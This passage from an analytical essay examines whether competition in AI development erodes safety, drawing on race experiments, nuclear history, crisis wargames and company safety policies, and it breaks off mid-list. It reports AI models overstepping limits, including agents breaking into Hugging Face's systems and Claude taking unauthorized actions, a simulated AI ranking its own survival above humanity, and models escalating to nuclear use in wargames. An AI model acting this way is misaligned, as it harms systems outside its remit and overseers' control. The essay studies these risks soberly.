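People were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so, and this was the clearest pattern. The coefficient for the opponent's last move is about 0.61, which gives an odds ratio of e^0.61, or about 1.8. Someone with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 65 per cent chance after the opponent chose it.

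That odds ratio applies only to a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, because the analysis includes interaction terms, which let the effect vary with the situation. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the odds ratio is about 2.7, though the evidence that the two cases differ is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model gives a smaller odds ratio of 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). That model includes a separate baseline level of Unsafe play for each pair, which may account for some of the copying effect.

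The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

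The game's rules may partly explain the reversal. Unsafe moves are faster, so people who often choose Unsafe tend to end up ahead, and this could hide a fear of falling behind. An experiment could separate the effect of the rules from that fear by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

### Does having a rival make people less careful?

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that this experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, because everyone in it had a rival.

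Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, did compare people with and without competition, but on the broader question of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They asked 45 research teams to each design an experiment, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. About half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity or donations to charity.

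Competition made behaviour worse on average, but only by 0.086 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person under competition behaved worse than about 53 per cent of people without it, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect. The effect also varied a great deal between experimental designs. If the effects also follow a bell curve, Huber and colleagues' estimate of that variation implies that competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten.

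None of these experiments was about safety in a race, where the pressure may be stronger. But they give reason to doubt that competition reliably makes people behave worse. They are also a reason not to rely too heavily on any one race experiment, since another reasonable design might have produced a different result.

### A head start in an arms race

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) gave some players a head start in a game about attacking a rival rather than cutting corners. Two people earned a few Australian dollars in each of 12 rounds, and in any round either could spend AU$1 on a "rocket". For AU$1.50, a player with more rockets could strike the other, who then lost all earlier earnings and 90 per cent of later ones. If the players had equal numbers of rockets, a strike ruined both. The instructions called rockets "tokens" and strikes "deactivation" so that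 players wouldn't think of war.

Nobody could make money by attacking, so players who cared only about money, and trusted that the others did too, would never have bought a rocket. But fear can lead people to attack. In an earlier, simpler game by Abbink and de Haan, up to 80 per cent of players attacked.

When one player started with half a rocket more, so that the two could never be tied, strikes became much more common. This fits Stafford and colleagues' finding that a narrow lead can be more dangerous than a tie. In their model, however, the state that is slightly behind gambles, whereas in this game the danger came from the stronger player, who alone could strike and survive.

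Strikes became much rarer when players couldn't see each other's rockets, because an attacker might be the weaker side, but players didn't buy significantly fewer rockets. Trade between players also reduced strikes, without necessarily stopping the arms race. For AI, this suggests that secrecy could deter an attack on a rival but do little to slow the race.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to people. Each model played against copies of itself, producing 60 records of play per model to compare with 340 human ones. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

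| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% |

Some of the models followed rigid policies. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its choices were extreme compared with the human players' but not unreasonable, because two Unsafe players can expect a slightly higher payoff than two Safe ones under the 10 per cent cap and a much lower one under the 90 per cent cap. GPT-5-nano mostly chose Safe whatever the cap. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time under the lowest cap and 54 per cent of the time under the highest.

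Pham and colleagues also sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play. The humans used all 11, but Claude Opus 5 used only two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as the humans, yet more than half of its records fitted none of the patterns. These models are therefore generally poor substitutes for human volunteers, even when their averages match.

In a separate test of several models, Pham and colleagues varied the instructions, describing the executive each model was playing as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. If a company ever let a model make such decisions, the company's instructions could affect them more than its choice of model.

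It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that isn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The larger models may do much better. Five of the seven are their makers' smaller and cheaper versions, so the results are weak evidence of how the most capable systems would play.

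Pham and colleagues ran another 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. By contrast, Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, found that war games between language models ended in conflict 65 per cent of the time with two players and 81 per cent with three.

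GPT-5.4-nano was far less careful in these larger races than in its two-player races, but the number of rivals may not be the reason. The larger races had no matching two-player condition, and adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone plays safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 points a round in a five-player race. However, a player gains slightly less by switching to Unsafe in the five-player race.

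### From volunteers to companies

Like the mathematical models, the race experiment assumes that caution slows development. It can show whether people will trade caution for speed, but not how much speed a real company would gain by cutting its safety work.

The stakes were also tiny. Under the 90 per cent cap, two players who were always safe could expect about £1.18 each, and two who were always unsafe about 14p each. People may take risks with a pound that they would never take with a company, but a £2 prize is also much less tempting than control of an industry.

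Each volunteer decided alone, within two minutes, against a stranger they couldn't talk to. A company's decision may pass through engineers, lawyers and a board, and a government's through a cabinet. Involving more people could lead to more caution, or it could leave nobody feeling responsible. Companies also have reputations to protect, and they can negotiate or agree to inspections. The experiment left out these ways of building trust, so we can probably learn more from it about a race without any agreement than about whether an agreement could work.

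The most important difference from a real AI race is that a player in the experiment could avoid all risk by finishing second. If an AI system caused a worldwide catastrophe, the developers who lost the race would be harmed along with everyone else.

Researchers studying climate change have run games in which everyone shares the loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes one in which each member of a six-person group received €40, and the group had ten rounds to pay a total of €120 into a common fund. If the group fell short, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. At a 90 per cent risk, people in a group that shared the cost equally would keep €20 each, while people in a group that paid nothing could expect only €4. Sharing the danger didn't guarantee cooperation even then, though about half of the groups reached the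 target without any authority to force them. Groups facing lower risks did worse.

Whether people cooperate to avoid a danger may depend more on what they know about it than on how bad it is. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, cooperation was almost assured when players knew exactly where a dangerous threshold lay, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do, but it collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. AI developers are closer to the second case, because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before losing control of it became a serious danger.

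## Past arms races and simulated crises

Past races between governments to build weapons that could destroy whole cities are the best real-world evidence on whether an AI race could end in war. Those governments had far more at stake than a volunteer who could win £2. But there have been very few such races, and none was quite like a race to build AI.

### The security dilemma

Steps that a state takes only to protect itself can make its rivals less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. If one country builds missile defences because it fears an attack, its neighbour can no longer count on its own missiles to deter one, so it builds more missiles. The first country then takes the buildup as proof that it was right to worry. AI may make this problem worse, because a system that finds the weak points in a country's own computer networks can also find them in a rival's,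 and the rival can't easily tell which use is intended.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thinks "security dilemma" describes military competition over AI much better than "arms race" does. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. He also applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term "arms race" for rivals whose military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, instead of the usual 4 or 5. By one estimate, the US Department of Defense put $5 billion into AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Even doubling that would have raised the department's budget by less than 1 per cent. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* treats the competition as commercial, with revenue and market share as the best measures of who is ahead.

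Scharre is probably right that competition over AI isn't an arms race, at least for the period he covers, but we can infer little from that about how dangerous it is. Even a reckless race to superintelligence among private companies wouldn't count as an arms race under Wallace's test, because hardly any of the spending would be military.

Scharre himself thinks the competition is dangerous. He worries that each side will automate more of its forces to keep up with the other's reaction times, until battles move too fast for people to control. Automated trading has already caused "flash crashes" in financial markets. Regulators can pause trading when that happens, but no regulator could pause a battle between two armies.

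He also fears that armed forces will skip tests to get AI into service first. They already tolerate a lot of accidents, which caused nearly 32 per cent of US military deaths from 2006 to 2020. During development of the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows that hurry can erode testing but not that a race would cause the hurry. Some officials do make that connection. Lawfare quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

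### The bomb, the missile gap and the Baruch Plan

The United States started its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb two months later.

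Fear of a rival can therefore start a project that continues without the rival. The Americans had other reasons to continue. They were still fighting Japan, they had spent nearly $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. An AI company that learned its competitors were years behind would also have other reasons to continue. The case is weaker evidence that racing makes people careless. Before the test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead only after concluding that it couldn't.

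In the late 1950s, American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but belief in this "missile gap" led it to build more missiles. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* describes the same logic in American fears of falling behind China in AI.

This is good evidence that one side's belief in a race is enough to start one. Satellite photographs of Soviet bases eventually corrected the mistake, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The build-up that the mistake had prompted alarmed the Soviet Union, and the American lead was one of the reasons the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

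In 1946 the United States, which then had the only atomic bombs, tried to stop the nuclear race before it began. Under its proposal, the Baruch Plan, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, the United States would give up its bombs once inspections and controls were in place, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections afterwards. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. It might have done so even if the plan had been adopted, since Stalin was already building one.

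Later agreements required much less. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, where other countries could detect the tests from a distance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their missiles, which each side could count by satellite. By 1987 they trusted the process enough to let each other's inspectors into their bases and scrap a whole class of missiles. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

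These successes came when the two sides were closer to equal and each could check what the other was doing. They also followed a dangerous race in which both sides built enough weapons to destroy each other many times over. The record would be fairly encouraging if an AI race allowed time for that kind of slow learning. But if a lead of a few months could decide the outcome, the Baruch Plan would be the more relevant case, because a single agreement would have to work before either side had any experience of trusting the other. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties.

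### Restraint and cheating

States have sometimes given up a weapon without being forced to. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Harvard International Review counts the convention among the great successes of the Cold War.

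The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in the world. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty had no system of inspections, so nobody could prove the breach at the time.

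Still, the Americans suspected cheating for years and didn't restart their own programme. They had nuclear weapons, which made biological ones less useful, so a rival's secret lead didn't threaten them much. An AI treaty would be harder to keep under similar suspicion if both sides believed a secret lead could be decisive.

A more recent act of restraint concerns AI directly. In 2024, after a year of diplomacy, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). Both sides gave up very little, since neither seemed to want a machine to make that decision, so we can't infer from the agreement whether they would give up something they did want.

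### Only survivors can look back

Nobody can study an arms race that destroyed civilisation, because no historians would be left. If the Cold War had happened in a hundred worlds and ended in a war that killed everyone in 40 of them, historians in the other 60 would all find that nuclear rivals avoid disaster, and they could learn nothing about the other 40 from their own survival.

Even without this problem, the record would be weak evidence of safety. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet test in 1949, there would still have been a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for the next 77 years.

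Survivors can learn from near misses, but the lessons are ambiguous. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. That could mean that the world was very lucky, or that systems with people in them are better at catching mistakes than they look. The smaller steps towards collapse are easier to study. Most of the countries that misjudged rivals, kept projects going or cheated on treaties survived, so we can know quite a lot about how governments do these things.

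### People playing through a crisis

Tabletop exercises let people act out hypothetical AI crises. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years and reported that races tended to be destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements, but many proved fragile. The facilitators help decide the consequences of players' choices, so their own expectations probably influence how the games end.

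The same difficulty is easier to see in the AI Futures Project's exercises. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a group of about a dozen. Each half-hour round represented a few months at the pace forecast in AI 2027. Dice rolls determined the AI's values, and Adler's roll produced a system that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Such an exercise can show how people might deal with a misaligned AI, but not how likely one is.

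Another participant took part in two sessions. In one, a US government that was unusually competent and worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China tried to lead the pause but couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support it, because they were afraid of opposing the United States, and the AIs won easily. At one point non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories even more valuable to everyone. Two sessions are limited evidence, but they suggest that it matters a great deal which country wants to stop. A country that is behind may have nothing to offer the others in exchange for stopping, because it has no lead to give up.

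RAND has run many more exercises. According to Girven, who works on them there, it had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. The sessions lasted two hours each and totalled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players per session. RAND now says on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations.

Players in RAND's exercises act as the US president's senior security advisers and finish by recommending what to do. The exercises offer some evidence of how officials and experts might reason, but they can't show how often a race goes wrong because they stop before any victory or disaster. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which players learned that China had begun a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months. In the scenario, an American company then said it had already built AGI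 and asked the government for help.

The players disagreed largely about what being first to build AGI would bring. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about threats to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players also wanted a quick way to check whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. The missile gap is a good reason to want such a check, since a government in a hurry may act on a false belief before anyone can test it.

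Other RAND exercises begin after a disaster has started and examine how a government would cope with it, which bears on whether anyone could stop a failure in time. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten sessions, with 119 participants, on a pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus.

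Whether an AI race could cause collapse through war also depends on whether a limited conflict would spread. The Heritage Foundation describes an exercise called Azure Dragon, in which 15 academics, officers, congressional staff and think-tank experts played out a war over Taiwan. The exercise and some AI simulations based on it suggested that conventional fighting could lead to a limited nuclear war, but that this wouldn't automatically become an all-out one. A limited nuclear war would be catastrophic for the region but wouldn't necessarily cause civilisation to collapse.

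### Language models in command

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and occasionally a simulated accident made a move more extreme than the one the model had chosen, without the opponent being told it was an accident.

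The table shows how often each model took these steps, as a share of the times it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side only 14 times, so 7 per cent is a single case. In that case Gemini chose all-out war, the only time any model did so deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of an accident, though it had already chosen moves close to the top of the escalation ladder.

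The models chose none of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines seem to have had a large effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation. But the side that is behind in a race to superintelligence could feel that it faces a similar deadline, and Tan's model of a sprint near the finish follows the same logic.

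Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that games like these are evidence about language models and not about human leaders. They think the models' aggression is roughly what we should expect from their training data. Famous works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the internet. The design of the games may also have made the models more aggressive. For example, Payne told them that one of the leaders was unpredictable, so some of the recklessness may have come from playing that role.

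In a much larger test, models chose nuclear options less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios written by experts in international relations, along with 75 scenarios on other nuclear questions. In each crisis, the models advised a nuclear-armed state and chose from five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using it, threatening nuclear force, or using it. The share of nuclear choices ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and most of these were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, at 1.9 per cent of the time, but it also chose no escalation most often.

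The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a single game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 26 per cent of games of that length. That is still far below Payne's figures, so the number of turns can't explain the whole gap. Opponents who retaliate, stakes that rise from turn to turn, and different versions of the models probably explain some of the rest.

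Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. They asked every question five times, shuffling the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A government that relied on such advice could get a different recommendation by asking again. Seven of the eight models were most willing to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that raised the stakes and mentioned a nuclear strike made three models more willing to choose one.

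For any of this to cause a war, a government would have to give the models real influence. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. But even when a human makes the decision, AI can influence the advice and intelligence that reach the leader.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals may stop each other from finishing the race. A country that tries to build a superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger its rival's survival, or keep control and perhaps become strong enough to dominate its rival. The rival therefore has a strong reason to disable the project first. Once both countries understand this, neither has much to gain from trying. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction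 of the Cold War.

The sabotage could begin quietly, with spies or a cyberattack, and end with the bombing of data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents: Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear research in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These show that states sabotage dangerous projects, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage deters anyone, because all three governments went ahead with their programmes. North Korea built a bomb, and in 2025 Israel and the United States moved from computer viruses to bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Also, none of the targets could retaliate on equal terms, as China or the United States could.

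The main objection to MAIM is that it invites pre-emptive strikes. Under ordinary nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, so everyone can wait as long as nobody attacks. Under MAIM, a country has to attack a rival that hasn't attacked anyone, based on a guess about what the rival's computers will soon be able to do.

The guess matters a great deal. Let p be the chance that the rival's project will end in disaster for you, L the loss if it does, and W the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of a wider war. If the attack is sure to work, it is worthwhile when

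p × L > W.

If L is 100 and W is 15, both invented values, a country would attack once it put p above 15 per cent. If the true chance were 5 per cent but its intelligence services estimated 30, it would start a war because of a mistake like the missile gap. A cyberattack with an expected harm to the attacker of 2 would be worthwhile at any p above 2 per cent. Low-risk sabotage therefore makes attacks more likely, but each one is less likely to start a war.

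Defenders of MAIM reply that missiles are a last resort, to be used only if covert sabotage and cyberattacks fail. *Against racing to AGI*, which prefers deterrence to racing, adds that if both sides believed the threat, both would slow down and nobody would need to carry it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect states to attack threatening projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. If they are right, an open race has the same danger of pre-emptive strikes, and it is safer for each side to know in advance what would provoke one.

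I think this reply is strongest while quiet sabotage still works.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance and security could remove that option and leave only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Each side also has to see what the other is building and be able to disrupt it. A country that couldn't see its rival's work would have to rely on its fears, and one that could hide or protect its data centres would have less reason to hold back.

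Quiet sabotage could also become routine instead of deterring anyone. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma in which both would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. If the attacks never stopped, each one would be another chance for a mistake to start a war.

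Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose instead making it less dangerous to come second. They want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against weapons a rival's AI might produce. This would lower L in the inequality above. If L fell from 100 to 30 and a country would still lose 15 by attacking, attacking would make sense only if the country put the chance of disaster above 50 per cent, instead of 15. Resilience would help less if a rival's AI escaped everyone's control, since defences against another country's weapons might not withstand a superintelligence.

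## What competition has done to safety at the leading AI companies

Governments have so far done more planning than racing, but the leading AI companies have competed openly for years. Their record is the most direct test of the claim that racing makes developers less careful, but it is hard to interpret because nobody can see what any of them would have done without rivals. Huber and colleagues could randomly assign volunteers to compete or not, whereas the best evidence about AI companies is usually the reasons they gave for their decisions. A company might well blame its rivals rather than admit that it wanted the revenue.

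### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will use if a model has them. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would still have to confirm that the rival had done this, announce that it was lowering its own safeguards, judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep them stronger than the rival's.

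Competition clearly caused this clause, which would have no purpose without rivals. But it doesn't lower any safeguard until OpenAI uses it. Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers behaved a little like this when they became more likely to choose Unsafe after an opponent had done so, though OpenAI promises to stay somewhat safer than the company it is responding to. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to reduce their safeguards to just above its own level.

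Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped a pledge from the first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem: the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without making the world safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

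Anthropic's withdrawal of its most demanding promise is the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety policy. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and it named its rivals as the reason for the withdrawal, though it may have had others. Withdrawing a promise is also different from skipping a precaution, and about six months later Anthropic paused some of its training, though no policy required it to.

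Anthropic mainly gave up predictability. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent", which leaves outsiders, including rivals, to decide whether they trust the company's leaders. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing in the middle range of danger only because each expects the other to, and a statement of intent is a weaker basis for that expectation than a commitment.

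### Less time to test

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. One former tester said it took two months of testing to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in the results.

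Automation could explain much of the time saved, since a computer can run tests in an afternoon that used to take a team weeks. But it is less good at finding problems that nobody has thought to test for. The report is decent evidence that testing got shorter, but weaker evidence that it got worse or that pressure from rivals was the cause, because it relies on anonymous insiders whose account the company disputes.

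Companies are also releasing models more often. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, noted in November 2026 that Google DeepMind had just released its fourth model in seven weeks. Faster releases leave less time to study each model before the next one arrives. But many releases are modest updates that need less study, and AI now speeds up research, so a company without competitors might also have started releasing models more often.

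Independent ratings measure the quality of the companies' safety work but do little to explain it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in the summer of 2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind got a C−, and two Chinese companies failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. All seven were competing to build advanced AI, so competition alone can't explain why one got a C+ and another an F. Competition may help explain why even the best grade was mediocre, but the difficulty of the problem may also be a reason.

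### Two resignations

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too. Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

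Both men knew their companies from the inside, and people who resign usually give something up, so their judgement that safety was inadequate deserves weight. But it doesn't show that competition was responsible, because a company can have a bad culture for many reasons. Employees who leave in protest also aren't a random sample of those who know the facts.

Resignations could also affect safety directly. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If many of them did, the companies might find it harder to hire and to defend their reputations, but the remaining decision-makers would be less worried about safety than those who left.

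### When a company holds back

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. It withheld the model from general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. In *Dario's weird race to the top*, Bau (2026) applauded the decision because Anthropic made it while it had a huge and growing income from coding agents and faced "cutthroat competition with OpenAI". He expected Wall Street and the national security establishment to press for a quick end to the pause. In June the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

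Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from sale in April, which shows that competition doesn't always override caution. But the company may have been able to do this because it was ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence, judged that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a lead like that lets the front-runner be careful. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop a company from using it in its own research, which matters more than sales in a race to superintelligence.

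Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can be made to improve safety, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

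The mechanism is plausible. Askell and colleagues doubted that customers could judge how safe a complex model is, but AI researchers choosing an employer are much better placed to do so. However, the evidence for it comes from Amodei, whose strategy it supports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think the company wants to hear about. His bigger objection is that a company has to race towards superintelligence itself to get its rivals to improve their safety practices this way. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

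By September 2026 the two leading companies seemed to be competing on safety. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that, after incidents of its own, it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

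Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought each company was trying to look more attentive to safety than its rivals without slowing down so much that customers would defect. This suggests that the race to the top is limited, with rivals matching each other's precautions only when these barely slow them down or when frightening incidents have made doing nothing more damaging. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

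### The call to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,324 signatures by the count that Willison (2026) quotes. The letter requested the means to slow down but left open when anyone should use them and by how much. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, complained that it wasn't clear what "pacing" meant.

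Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not signed when Astral Codex Ten reviewed the list in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, but his company had endorsed the letter. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, had not signed either, and their companies had said nothing in support.

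Amodei (2026) went further in September, giving two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could cause a catastrophe. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

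Amodei also explained how developers could use the time gained by slowing down. In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, he thought there was no good use for one, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act for long on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

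His plan had three steps:

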